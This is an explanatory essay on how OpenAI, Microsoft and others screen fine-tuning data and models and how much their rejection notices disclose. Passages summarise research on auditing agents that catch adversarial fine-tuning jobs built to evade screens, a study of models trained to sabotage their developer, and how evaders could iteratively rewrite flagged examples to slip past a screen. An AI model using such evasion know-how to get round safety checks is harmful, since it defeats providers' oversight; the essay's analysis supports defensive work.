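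*Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* includes the event log of a job from February 2026 that failed during testing. Training took about 47 minutes, and OpenAI began testing the fine-tuned model as soon as it was created. It started a second attempt after 11 minutes and a third half an hour later, each time because of an "internal error", and then failed the job. Several other customers had the same problem with different datasets, so the fault is far more likely to be in OpenAI's service than in their data.

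The problem recurred in May, when a customer wrote in *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again* that three runs on two base models had ended in the same way, with nothing on OpenAI's status page. The customer said the February fault had gone away without an official explanation of its cause, and asked whether a model remains usable if the test never finishes. OpenAI's guide covers models that fail the test, but it doesn't say what happens when the test itself fails to run.

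Rewriting the training data is a waste of effort if the test itself broke down, but some customers tried new datasets before concluding that the fault lay elsewhere. Customers can usually tell what happened from the log, which lists the categories where the model missed the threshold if it failed the test, and shows an error message and repeated attempts if the test broke down.

A verdict can be just as confusing. *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?* describes a $500 job that a customer ran to teach a model a DSL, a small programming language built for one purpose. OpenAI blocked the resulting model for "harassment". The customer insisted that the data contained no negative words, and reported several earlier false alarms on jobs costing about $5 each. OpenAI's automated support later told the customer that it had never taken the $500, because the job had failed.

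OpenAI may be right that the model is unsafe even if the customer's data is harmless. Training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* cites an experiment in which examples with lists or mathematical formats tended to do more damage than other harmless data. A model trained on thousands of lines of a technical language might well become more likely to write an abusive message on request. Or the test may have been wrong. The customer could have judged this from the test questions and the model's answers, but not from a category name alone.

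### An agent that examines the data and the model together

OpenAI and Microsoft describe checking the training file and checking the fine-tuned model as separate steps. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tried combining them in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*. They gave an AI agent the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned model, and asked it to score the risk of the whole job from 0 to 10. Schulman works at Thinking Machines and Carlini at Anthropic, both AI companies.

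The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4. It could read individual training examples, get a summary of the whole file, ask both models the same question and compare their answers, and write short programs. It could also run a standard set of 330 harmful requests and adapt them to anything suspicious it had found in the data. The agent chose which tools to use and in what order, and stopped when it had enough evidence for a score.

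Egler and colleagues tested the agent on 13 fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's models. Eight were deliberately harmful and had got past the existing defences, and five were harmless. The agent audited each model 20 times with each combination of tools, more than 1,400 audits in all. The researchers then set the risk-score threshold so that the agent would raise a false alarm in no more than a chosen share of its audits of harmless models.

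| What the agent could use | Detection with no false positives | Detection with 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% |
| Standard harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Training data, questions and adapted requests | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| The same, plus summaries and programs | 6.2% | 56.2% |

The standard requests alone, the closest match to a fixed test of the finished model, exposed fewer than one in five of the harmful models. Access to the training data improved detection the most, because the agent could use the data to decide what to ask. But the researchers chose difficult cases, so a fixed test would probably do better against cruder misuse.

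The main result was a detection rate of 56.2% with 1% false positives, but extra tools didn't always help. For a provider that wanted no false positives, the smaller set of tools would be much better. When a second agent reviewed ten separate audits, using only the training data and questions to the models, the detection rate was 49.4% with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single audit.

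The 1% false positive rate is based on little evidence, a single false alarm in 100 audits of just five harmless models. Even if the rate held up in practice, most of the flagged jobs could be harmless. If 100 of every 100,000 fine-tuning jobs were malicious, the agent would catch about 56 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones.

One of the harmless models that scored high had been trained on insecure code written for teaching, and another on text in Kashmiri, a language with little training data. Egler and colleagues considered some of the high scores justified because the Kashmiri model occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't very helpful or coherent. Security teaching and neglected languages are ordinary academic subjects, so researchers could face a disproportionate number of false alarms.

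The authors don't regard the agent as ready for commercial use, because attackers could still often evade it and audits would need to be cheaper. Stronger models than Claude Sonnet 4 have come out since, and may well do better. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But the saboteurs weren't trained to hide their sabotage, and a provider could hardly assign a person to every customer's fine-tuning job.

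An auditing agent can give reasons for its score, which matters to anyone whose model is blocked. Egler and colleagues required their agent to support its score with evidence, and its reports often identified both the pattern in the training data and the answers that confirmed the problem. A provider using such an agent would have a written reason for each refusal, even if it didn't share that reason.

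## What a rejection notice says and leaves out

A provider that rejects a file has already screened the data, so it could tell the customer a good deal about what went wrong. How much the customer learns depends on the company and on which check failed. At OpenAI, this has also changed over time, and customers now apparently learn less than they used to.

### A scale of disclosure

Rejection notices are easier to compare on a scale of how much they disclose, from only the verdict to the rule that an example broke. The table shows what a notice at each level might look like for the university group's file, assuming it holds 500 graded comments.

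| Level | What the notice might contain |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | File refused |
| Category | Hate |
| Number of flagged examples | Hate, 12 examples |
| Line numbers | Hate, lines 31, 78, 204 and nine others |
| Scores | Line 31, hate, 0.62 against a threshold of 0.5 |
| Rule broken | Line 31 breaks the ban on harassment, because the answer is itself a threat |

A notice can skip a level, for example by giving a count but no category.

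The same level of detail can help one customer much more than another. A company with 5,000 customer-service chats can use the category "hate", because only a few of its chats are probably hateful. The university group learns almost nothing from it, since hateful comments are the subject of its file. The number of flagged examples would help the group more. If the screen flagged 12 comments out of 500, removing them might be enough. If it flagged 430, the group would know that editing couldn't fix the file.

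Line numbers would let the group read 12 comments instead of 500, and scores would show whether those comments were only just over the threshold. Naming the rule would tell the group what it had supposedly done wrong. The category of a text isn't enough to show this, because usage policies cover what people do with a model.

### How OpenAI's file notices changed

OpenAI's fine-tuning guide doesn't reproduce the notices customers get when a file fails, so the history of those notices comes from what customers quoted or described on the company's forum. Many of the posts have no visible date, but the models customers mention indicate their rough order, and a few replies give exact days.

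The earliest evidence comes from a late 2023 thread, *Fine-tuning flagged Moderation Policy customization*, to which Diet (2023) replied on 15 December. In it, a customer who worked in healthcare complained that OpenAI was flagging "multiple lines" of a training file, including some that contained people's names or search results. Another customer had sent single lines to the moderation endpoint, which passed them, but found the same lines flagged in the fine-tuning dashboard. Nobody quoted the notice itself, but the customers wrote as if they could see which lines had failed.

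In a later complaint, *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a customer asked whether OpenAI was "no longer letting us know which lines violated a moderation category". This also suggests that OpenAI once disclosed line numbers, and probably categories too.

The next notice appears in *Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on hateful content*, an undated forum thread whose number places it between the December 2023 thread and the complaints about GPT-4o mini. A customer who wanted to train a model to respond to hate speech learned that the moderation API had flagged too many examples "in the following categories: hate". The notice recommended using the free API to find and remove those examples.

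That notice discloses a category, and its reference to the API made it more useful. If the endpoint had produced the flags, a customer could run the file through it again to recover the line numbers and scores. This would work only if the endpoint and the file screen gave the same results, but in December 2023 customers had already found lines where the results differed.

OpenAI may have stopped identifying lines by then, or the dashboard may still have listed them and the customer may have copied only the main message.

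Rejection notices for GPT-4o mini no longer named a category. One customer in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* was using the version of that model dated 18 July 2024, so the thread can't be much older than that, and it was still getting replies in June 2025. The notice that customers quote there contains no category, line number or advice about the API, so on the scale it is a verdict only. It attributes the refusal to "our moderation system", which could mean any kind of check, whereas the earlier notice attributed the flags to "our moderation API".

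OpenAI's support staff also recommended using the endpoint, in a reply to a political researcher in the same thread, and recommended changing or removing anything problematic. For more detail, they referred the researcher to a help page on how OpenAI identifies problematic content on its "services for individuals", although fine-tuning is a service for developers. Nothing in the reply was specific to the researcher's file.

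Customers in six threads quote the main sentence of this notice in the same words, so its text is well established, but the opening varies. In older posts, the job fails because of an "invalid training file". In *Fine-tuning blocked* and *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, it fails because of an "unsafe training file". "Unsafe" is probably the later wording, because the *Fine-tuning blocked* customer was using the GPT-4.1 family, whose first versions date from April 2025. It's a little clearer than "invalid", which could also mean a formatting error, but it doesn't show where the problem is.

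The notice identifies which file failed. A customer in *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs* received it sometimes for the training file and sometimes for the validation file. For someone with 800 training examples and 200 validation examples, this somewhat narrows the search for the problem examples.

The evidence for the older notices is much weaker. One customer quoted the "hate" notice, and the evidence that notices gave line numbers in 2023 comes from indirect remarks. The notices may also have differed by model rather than by date, in which case GPT-3.5 customers could have kept seeing categories after GPT-4o mini customers stopped seeing them. Nobody can test this any more. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the scheduled shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Once OpenAI stops accepting fine-tuning jobs in January, no one will be able to trigger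 the current notice either.

### "Too many examples" or a forbidden aim

OpenAI's current notice doesn't tell the customer which of its two grounds applied: too many violating examples, or an attempt to create violating outputs.

If a file has too many violating examples, deleting some of them should eventually bring it under the limit. But if OpenAI objects to what the model would learn to write, deleting a few may achieve nothing, because the model would learn the same behaviour from the rest. The university group might weaken its grader by deleting the most abusive comments, even though OpenAI's objection was to the answers.

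The wording also makes a refusal hard to argue with, because the customer can't tell from it whether the provider found too many bad examples or suspected an attempt to build a harmful model. The customer could answer the first objection by showing that the examples are harmless, but would do better to answer the second by explaining the project. With only the notice, the customer has to do both, without knowing which examples to defend.

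Customers have asked about what the notices omit. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, one asked whether OpenAI allows any violating examples or applies a threshold, and another asked how anyone could know what to change if the screen had flagged one political comment among 1,000 lines. The customer in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* asked whether there was a hidden limit on the "cumulative risk across all samples". In *Fine tuning is almost impossible*, a customer whose entries had scored as low as 0.000064 on the moderation endpoint complained of being given neither a reason nor the offending line. That customer had resorted to submitting entries separately to see which ones OpenAI would accept.

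The "or" may reflect the two systems that OpenAI used in 2023. The classifier was suited to counting bad examples, and the GPT-4-based system could assess what a file was meant to teach. If each ground corresponds to one of these systems, OpenAI's records should show which one rejected a given file, and the company could share that without identifying any lines in the file. This is a guess, since OpenAI hasn't explained the sentence.

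### What OpenAI discloses about images

OpenAI originally used the same message about images for both policy violations and technical faults. This was less informative than naming a category, because the message listed every possible cause rather than the one that applied.

In *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, a participant who appears to work at OpenAI said the company had kept its rejection messages "intentionally vague at first to prevent abuse" and was making them more specific. OpenAI would tell customers why it had skipped pictures but not which ones, unless a picture was so clearly in violation that it blocked the whole file.

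This distinction is strange because customers would learn the position of the worst material in a file, which is the material they are most likely to know about already, but not the position of a harmless picture that the screen had skipped by mistake. It also differs from OpenAI's treatment of text, where customers whose whole file has failed get no line numbers.

The same thread has a rare public example of OpenAI giving out line numbers. The participant looked up the fine-tuning job of the customer with the industrial photographs and posted the line numbers of 12 entries, all within the first 16 lines of the file. The customer then reported finding faces in some of the pictures. The line numbers made a baffling refusal easy to check, but the customer got them only because someone with access to the file happened to be reading the forum.

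### Microsoft's notices

Microsoft promises to tell customers which type of harm it found, both when it refuses a data file and when it blocks a fine-tuned model. In its documentation, the sample message for a refused file lists "hate_fairness, self_harm, violence" and asks the customer to fix the data. The sample for a blocked model lists violence and self-harm. Neither message includes the number of problems found or a line number.

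The notices that customers have posted give a little more detail. In October 2024, Cohen received one that listed the category "violence" and the heading "Harmful lines per harm type", with nothing after it. Cohen complained that Microsoft's website didn't show which rows were at fault, so the field was presumably empty on Cohen's screen too.

Four months later, Ayala posted the notice that read "violence (70)". By then Microsoft had changed the heading to "Samples of harmful lines per harm type" and added the label "Line numbers", followed by an arrow. In the post, nothing comes after the arrow. Unlike Cohen, Ayala didn't complain about this, so the numbers may have been lost when Ayala copied the message to the forum. Alternatively, a fault may have left the field blank, or Microsoft may have decided not to fill it. The label suggests that Microsoft at least considered disclosing the line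 numbers.

A notice about images, which Hassan K (2025) posted a week after Ayala, is the most informative of all. It gives a reason and a number for every kind of skipped picture:

| Reason | Pictures skipped |
|---|---|
| Not an image | 889 |
| Image too large | 35 |
| Contains a CAPTCHA | 131 |
| Contains faces | 6 |
| Contains people | 1 |

It also gives the limit of 200 skipped examples. The format matches "violence (70)" in Ayala's notice, which makes it more likely that the 70 is a count of lines and not a score.

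These numbers help a customer work out why the service rejected the file. If the screen counted each picture once, it skipped 924 for technical reasons and 138 for their content. The content rules alone would have left the file under the limit, so the first thing to investigate is why the service failed to recognise 889 files as images. Hassan K said that the pictures, which showed engineering documents and equipment, all opened normally. If the customer had received an OpenAI notice that didn't separate the reasons, they might have spent days checking the pictures for faces.

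The image notice also identifies the rule that each skipped picture broke, because the rules for images are simple. For example, a picture with a face in it breaks the rule against faces. For text, however, a category such as "violence" does not establish whether the customer has broken any rule.

Microsoft's newer text notices may be less informative. SkillsMP, a third-party website, hosts a copy of *azure-ai-fine-tuning*, a set of instructions that help AI coding assistants use Microsoft's service. The instructions quote the error "User data has failed data safety check", which reports the failure without explaining it. They may quote only the beginning of a longer message, and a third-party copy is weak evidence of what customers see today.

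For this error, the instructions provide a separate program for finding the rows at fault. The program sends each row to Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's public service for rating harmful content, which scores four kinds of harm from 0 to 7. A customer can then get line numbers and scores, as OpenAI's customers can from the moderation endpoint. In both cases, this information comes from a tool outside the notice and may differ from the result that caused the refusal.

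According to the same instructions, Microsoft may reject reinforcement fine-tuning data as "model reasoning extraction". This isn't one of the four categories that Microsoft promises in its documentation to report (violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm). If the instructions are accurate, a customer who checked a file for only those four would have missed a possible reason for rejection.

### Notices about the finished model

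OpenAI is more open about its post-training check than about its file screen, since it names the categories in which a model failed. It evidently thinks that naming them is useful to customers and safe at this stage. It used to name categories for at least some rejected files too.

The results may be hard to find. The fine-tuning guide directs customers to events of the type "moderation_checks", but OpenAI's technical reference for the event log lists only "message" and "metrics".

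Customers' reports are mixed too. The customer who lost a $500 fine-tuning job in *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?* knew that the category was harassment. The customer who posted *This fine-tuned model was blocked due to its tendency to produce outputs* got a general notice that the model tends to violate the usage policies, and had no idea what had gone wrong. That customer may have overlooked the category results, or the job may have run before OpenAI began sharing them.

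The evidence for Amazon and Google comes from documentation alone. Amazon's message about Anthropic's terms gives only a verdict. Google gives the positions of dropped examples, but its documentation describes this only for technical faults.

| Provider and stage | Level of disclosure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, text file, late 2023 | Line numbers, probably with categories | Customers' remarks |
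| OpenAI, text file, GPT-3.5 | Category | One customer's quotation |
| OpenAI, text file, GPT-4o mini onward | Verdict only | Quotations in six threads |
| OpenAI, image file | Verdict and a list of possible reasons, with more specific reasons promised | Customers' reports and a participant who appears to work at OpenAI |
| OpenAI, finished model | Category | OpenAI's guide; customers' reports vary |
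| Microsoft, text file, 2024–2025 | Category, later with the number of flagged examples | Documentation and two customers' quotations |
| Microsoft, text file, newer wording | Verdict only, if the quotation is complete | Third-party copy of instructions |
| Microsoft, image file, 2025 | Rule broken and number of skipped examples, plus the limit | One customer's quotation |
| Microsoft, finished model | Category | Documentation |
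| Amazon, file for an Anthropic model | Verdict only | Documentation |
| Google, training file | Line numbers for some technical faults; unknown for content | Documentation |

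## Why providers withhold the triggering example, and whether the reasons hold

No provider appears to have explained officially why its rejection notices leave out the example at fault. The "Why we're doing this" section of OpenAI's *Safety checks* covers users blocked for suspicious biological or chemical activity. For fine-tuning, the page refers readers to the fine-tuning guide, which gives no reason either. Microsoft promises to name the categories of harm but doesn't explain why it gives no more detail than that. In *Transparency & content moderation* (May 2026), OpenAI says it "may" give users details and reasons when it acts against their content or activity, but the page doesn't mention fine-tuning.

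The closest thing to a stated reason is a remark in *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, from someone who appears to work at OpenAI, that the company had kept its messages vague "to prevent abuse". The remark was only about images. The other reasons are inferences from how the checks work and from the arguments banks, insurers and police forces have made for keeping their own automated decisions secret.

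### Detail could teach evaders where the line is

If a provider gave the line numbers of flagged examples, someone who wants a harmful model could rewrite only those examples and resubmit the file. After enough rounds, the file might pass and still teach the model the same harmful behavior.

Legal scholars call this gaming. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) describes a series of moves and countermoves in which people change their behaviour to get better treatment from an algorithm, and its designers then correct the algorithm. The paper defines gaming as changing the algorithm's estimate without changing the quality it is meant to measure. For a training file, the estimate is the screen's score and the quality is the harm the finished model could do. A customer who lowers a harmful file's score without reducing that harm has gamed the screen. If the university group rewords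 its instruction so that the screen classifies it as a grading task, the score also falls, but the group has only corrected a mistake, because its model was never going to be harmful.

Decision makers often cite gaming as a reason for secrecy, but *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) argues that they overstate the risk. Disclosure leads to gaming only when the rule relies on a loose proxy (a measurable stand-in only weakly tied to what the decision maker wants to know), people can easily change the proxy, and they understand how the rule combines its inputs. A short applicant for a job stacking shelves can't make herself taller after learning that the employer prefers tall people, though she can point out that short people reach the lower shelves more easily. Canadian banks disclose how they assess mortgage applicants, and Cofone and Strandburg see no gaming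 there, because income, employment and savings are hard to change just for an application.

Training files do badly on this test. The words in a file are only a loose guide to whether it is harmful, and rewriting a sentence takes almost no effort. The customer also supplies all the evidence, whereas a bank can check an applicant's income with an employer. Cofone and Strandburg take comfort in how hard gaming can be, but most of that comfort doesn't carry over to fine-tuning, so the worry about evaders is serious.

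How serious this problem is depends on how much detail the provider gives. Cofone and Strandburg point out that some factors are so obviously relevant that people don't need to be told about them. Anyone who uploads a file of threats can guess that the provider looks for threats, so naming the category reveals very little. Listing the flagged lines reveals much more, because in a file of 500 examples it shows whether each one was flagged, whereas a bare refusal shows only that the file as a whole was rejected.

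Withholding the flagged lines slows evaders down. They can still learn from bare refusals, but they need many more attempts, and each one takes time and gives the provider a chance to notice the pattern. Even so, researchers have evaded file screens that gave them no detail, as Egler and colleagues report. When a harmful file passes the screen, there may be no flagged lines to withhold. Withholding flagged lines works mainly against cruder evaders, whom the screen is already fairly good at catching.

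### Secrecy can make a screen less accurate

Computer scientists have studied the same trade-off mathematically. *Strategic Classification* (2015) treats it as a game in which a decision maker commits to a rule, and people then spend money or effort to change what the rule measures and get a favourable result. The paper shows how to design rules that stay accurate when everybody knows them. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when people don't know the rule and have to guess it from other people's results, as customers do on OpenAI's forum.

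Call the provider's rule *f* and the customers' guess *g*. Let err(*f*, *f*) be the share of wrong decisions when customers know the rule and adapt to it, and err(*f*, *g*) the share when they adapt to their guess. The price of opacity is the difference:

err(*f*, *g*) − err(*f*, *f*)

If a screen misjudges 6% of files when customers know the rule and 9% when they have to guess it, publishing the rule would reduce the error rate by three percentage points. If the error rate were instead lower when customers guess, secrecy would be making the screen more accurate.

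Even a good guess can lead to many mistakes. Suppose a provider accepts files with a score of up to 0.50, but customers believe from forum posts that the limit is 0.55. Even if few files start out between those two numbers, customers with higher scores will edit their files down to 0.55, stop there, and fail. Had they known the real limit, they would have edited a little more and passed. Ghalme and colleagues proved that, in their model, everyone whose result changes in this way would have been accepted if the rule had been public, so secrecy harms those among them who deserved to pass.

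In experiments with loan requests, Ghalme and colleagues found that the price of opacity can be quite large. Secrecy could also disproportionately harm applicants with few social connections, because they have fewer results to learn from. Similarly, a doctoral student working alone has less to learn from than a laboratory whose members have already had several files refused.

A provider could accept all of this and still prefer secrecy. The price of opacity treats wrongly refusing a file and wrongly accepting one as equally bad, but a provider may think one dangerous model is worse than a hundred disappointed customers. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases in which the price was negative, meaning that secrecy reduced errors. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey, notes that the most accurate rule may have to include some randomness,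 which can be legally problematic. Randomness would also be hard to explain to a customer whose file was accepted once and rejected the next time.

Much of the newer work studies partial disclosure. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), a decision maker releases true but incomplete information. The right amount can improve accuracy, even though it gives everyone more opportunity to manipulate the result, because it helps qualified people pass without telling unqualified people enough to do the same. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) treats the choice of what to reveal as part of designing the rule, and also finds that openness can help but full disclosure isn't always best. Partial disclosure may also be fairer. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (2025) finds that the gap between groups can be smallest at a middle level of disclosure,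 at least when people take imperfect information at face value.

None of these papers tested a file screen, and a model of loan applicants may poorly predict how people who want to build something dangerous behave. But the results contradict the assumption that keeping a rule secret always makes it work better.

### The security principle against relying on secrecy

Cryptographers have long held that an encryption method should stay secure even if everyone knows how it works, because its security comes from a separate secret, the key. *The Routledge Handbook of the Philosophy of Engineering* (2020) calls this the Kerckhoffs principle.

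The principle fits file screens only loosely, since a screen has no key. A user can replace a leaked encryption key, but if evaders learn where a classifier makes mistakes, the provider may have to train a new one. The handbook also describes the value of secrecy as debated, partly because attackers must at least work to discover a hidden design.

CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, published a more moderate version of the principle. In this version, secrecy works in many cases and isn't bad in itself, but vendors shouldn't rely on it as their main protection. They should build several layers of defence so that the system can tolerate a flaw that becomes public.

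Hosted fine-tuning can have several layers too. The provider screens the file, checks the model after training, and can then monitor how customers use it. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk and emails a warning to an organisation that repeatedly reaches a high level. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access. OpenAI's fine-tunable models are older than GPT-5, so they may not get the same monitoring. Still, a provider with good later layers can be more open about the file screen. If it can't risk identifying a single flagged line, it is probably relying on that screen more than CERIAS would advise.

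### Some files have no single triggering example

A provider can't name the triggering example if there isn't one, as when a dataset is harmful only as a whole. There may also be no single trigger when a provider limits the number of flagged examples. If the limit is 10 and the screen flags 14, the file would still fail if any one of them were removed. But the provider can list all 14, which fully explains the refusal. The phrase "too many examples" in OpenAI's notice suggests that OpenAI could produce such a list for at least some of the files it refuses. Microsoft presumably could too, since its notices include counts.

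When a file is harmful only as a whole, the provider could still describe the pattern in a sentence or two, for instance by saying that the answers insult the person asking the question. It might draw on a report from an auditing agent like the one Egler and colleagues built. The lack of a single triggering example is therefore a good reason to omit a line number for such files, but not to withhold an explanation altogether.

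*How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, distinguishes three causes of opacity, which are deliberate secrecy, the public's lack of technical knowledge, and the difficulty of interpreting machine learning even for experts. A provider may be unable to explain why its classifier gave line 31 a score of 0.62 and line 32 a score of 0.31, but it can still tell the customer that the classifier flagged line 31. Leaving out the line number is a choice, and the difficulty of interpreting neural networks doesn't justify it. Cofone and Strandburg, who cite Burrell, similarly argue that the owners of even the most opaque systems can always disclose something.

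### Some material calls for a report to the authorities

A provider that finds sexual content involving children in a training file shouldn't tell the customer which examples to remove. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. A detailed notice could warn a suspect before investigators act, and would help them get the rest of the file accepted.

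This is the strongest reason for silence, but it covers only a small part of what the screens look for. It doesn't apply to election emails, film dialogue or graded comments from a news site. OpenAI is also willing to mention the category in some cases, since it is among those the company promises to name when a finished model fails its test. However, that test covers text the model produces, not material the customer has.

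An exception for this material would need careful design, because if a provider explained every other refusal, an unexplained one would reveal its cause. The provider could avoid this by sending the same notice, without an explanation, for this material and other serious categories, such as weapons and terrorism. Some researchers, including those who build tools to detect the grooming of children, would then still get no explanation and would need a human reviewer.

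### Explanations cost time and invite disputes

Adding line numbers to a rejection notice takes almost no work if the screen has already scored each example. Handling any disputes takes more, because a customer who knows that the provider objected to line 31 can contest that decision, and the provider has to respond.

If a provider refused 10,000 files a month, 5% of the customers asked for a review, and each review took 20 minutes, the reviews would take about 167 hours a month, or roughly one full-time employee's work. A provider with far more refusals would need a team. The real numbers aren't public, but the staffing cost seems manageable for companies of this size, especially if they charge for reviews or limit how many each customer can request.

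Vague notices create work too. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, customers described writing to OpenAI's support staff, researcher access team and safety specialists, and some had waited three weeks to a month without a reply. Two of them had generated their training data with ChatGPT and wondered whether OpenAI was blocking such data on purpose. Another customer pointed out that OpenAI had recommended using ChatGPT to generate training data at its developer events. A more specific notice could have prevented that discussion.

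Some disputes are also useful. The complaint in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* brought news of a fix, and the customer had a strong case because the same dataset had passed before. Most customers have no such comparison. The customer in *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?* could at least contest a named category. A customer told only that a file failed can do little more than insist that it is harmless, which gives the provider nothing to check.

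### Trade secrets, privacy and weak tests

Companies often defend secrecy by calling their systems trade secrets. Cofone and Strandburg describe how the Consumers Union, an American consumer group, tried to obtain the scoring models of four large insurers. The insurers won by claiming trade secret protection for the models and arguing that the public was better served if they stayed confidential.

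A customer who asks which lines caused a file to be refused is asking for much less than the scoring model. From a list of flagged lines, the customer would learn how the system judged one file and almost nothing about how to build a competing system. The list is closer to a credit score, which Americans can learn even though the formulas behind it are secret. The US tax authority is more secretive, and conceals both its formula for choosing whom to audit and the score it gives each taxpayer.

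Scores are more sensitive, because a competitor who collected enough of them could train an imitation. But OpenAI already gives out scores for any text through its moderation endpoint, and its developer documentation describes some of the synthetic data used to train the model behind it. The file screen may be a different and more valuable system. Even so, OpenAI can't easily argue that revealing a line number from one classifier would damage its business when it publishes this much about another.

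Privacy is another possible reason, since Microsoft limits what it stores about a customer's work. But a provider could put line numbers in the rejection notice without keeping a copy of the text, and the numbers would go only to the customer, who already has the text.

Secrecy can also protect a provider from embarrassment. Cofone and Strandburg observe that weak tests are the easiest to game, so the owner of a weak test has a good reason to hide it, and also an excuse for hiding how weak it is. If OpenAI listed the flagged lines, customers could publish the most obvious mistakes within a day. There is no evidence that OpenAI stopped naming categories to avoid embarrassment, but outsiders cannot rule it out.

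Cofone and Strandburg recommend improving the test instead of keeping it secret. An employer that chooses programmers by their magazine subscriptions has to hide the rule, since anyone can subscribe to a magazine. If it chose them by their grades in software engineering, it could announce the rule, and some applicants would study harder. A better test for a provider would depend less on vocabulary and more on what the finished model does. Such checks are still far from reliable, so for now this is a reason to invest in them, not to publish everything about the current screens.

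### What each level of disclosure gives away

Each reason for secrecy applies to some details more than others.

| Detail in the notice | What an honest customer gains | What an evader gains |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Knowledge that the file failed | The same |
| Category | A subject to look for, unless the whole file is about it | Very little, since the categories are mostly public |
| Number of flagged examples | An idea of whether editing could work | A way to measure progress between attempts |
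| Line numbers | A short list to check | The exact examples to change |
| Scores and threshold | A way to tell borderline cases from clear ones | The distance between each example and the limit |
| Rule broken | A specific error to correct or contest | A little more certainty about rules that are already public |

The risk doesn't rise steadily as a provider discloses more detail. Naming the broken rule would help honest customers a great deal, and would probably help evaders less than disclosing scores. As Cofone and Strandburg explain, knowing a decision's goal isn't enough to game it; people also need to know how the system measures whether they meet that goal. A provider could therefore name the category and the rule while keeping its scores and thresholds secret.

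Companies already disclose some parts of their systems and keep others secret. Cofone and Strandburg cite the discussion site Reddit, which published its code except for a small part that protects its voting system from automated accounts. Banks and credit bureaus disclose which factors they consider but not the exact weight of each.

The number of flagged examples is a harder case. The count is most useful when the provider also gives the limit, as Microsoft did in its notice about images, where the limit was 200. Publishing a limit for images is fairly safe because the provider doesn't train on the images it skips. With text, the provider may train on flagged examples if there are few enough. An evader who knew the limit would then know how much harmful material a file could contain without being rejected, and a small amount can be enough to damage a model. A provider could reasonably publish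 the count but withhold the limit for text.

### Middle courses

The easiest improvement would be to name the category in every rejection notice. Microsoft does this, and OpenAI did it in at least one notice about GPT-3.5. If naming categories had led to widespread evasion, both companies would have had a reason to stop. OpenAI did stop for training files, perhaps because of a bad experience, but it has not said so, and it still names categories for finished models. A category alone doesn't help everyone, as Cohen's complaint about Microsoft's notice shows. OpenAI could do more for such customers by stating which of its two grounds applied.

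Line numbers are riskier, so a provider could reserve them for verified customers. A university or company would prove its identity, describe its project and accept responsibility for how its staff use the information. People could still lie or steal accounts, but the provider would know whom to hold responsible and could withdraw the privilege. OpenAI already makes exceptions for trusted customers in its image rules. The main drawback is that independent researchers and small organisations, who are the least likely to know someone at the company, may fail the verification. Even so, a formal scheme would be fairer than the present situation, in which the only customer known to have received line numbers for a recent OpenAI file got them through a chance encounter on a forum.

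A provider could also show a sample of the flagged lines. Microsoft may have considered this, judging by the heading in Ayala's notice. If a screen flagged 430 of the university group's 500 comments, ten of them would be enough to show that the abuse in the prompts triggered the flags, regardless of the labels in the answers. Those ten lines would be much less useful to an evader, who would need to change all 430. But if a screen flags only 12 lines, a sample of ten reveals nearly all of them, so the sample would have to be smaller when there are fewer flags.

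Human review on request suits researchers best, because a person can see what a file is for. The reviewer can approve the file without telling the customer anything about the screen, which removes most of the risk of teaching people to evade it. But the provider's staff would read the customer's data, which a hospital or a company with confidential records might refuse to allow.

A request for review also gives the provider some information about the customer. In the signalling theory that Cofone and Strandburg use, a signal is informative if sending it is a small burden for people who have the quality in question and a large one for people who don't. An honest laboratory loses little by giving its name and asking an expert to read its file, while someone with a harmful file risks exposure. This only works if the provider answers such requests and doesn't count them against the customer.

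## What rejections do to research on sensitive subjects

A model learns to recognise threats and respond to hate speech from examples of them. A screen that checks the text without considering its purpose is therefore more likely to reject a thorough dataset than one with few such examples.

Filters on finished models cause the same problem, though the customer can at least see which words triggered the block. Müller (2025), in *Azure OpenAI*, asked on Microsoft's support forum about a system that writes up psychologists' and psychiatrists' dictated notes. Microsoft's filter reliably blocked phrases such as "no self-injury intentions", which clinicians have to record. A Microsoft moderator replied that the model can't inherently distinguish a clinical assessment from a real expression of intent, so it often treats both as high risk. Müller had already asked for an exception for self-harm.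 The moderator said Microsoft allows narrow exceptions, but only for tightly controlled clinical settings with documented safeguards. The thread doesn't show whether Müller received an exception.

### Projects that depended on the flagged text

The customer in the thread *Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on hateful content* wanted a model that writes counterspeech, or replies that undermine a hateful message. Every training example paired a hateful prompt with such a reply. OpenAI rejected the file for hate and recommended removing the flagged examples, which could have meant removing all of them. The customer asked whether this ended the project. The only person to reply, who didn't claim to speak for OpenAI, said the project wouldn't be possible on most large commercial models and recommended fine-tuning an uncensored open-source model instead.

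This file might well have passed a check of the answers alone, since they would have taught the model to write against hate. The problem was the prompts, which the customer couldn't remove because the task required them.

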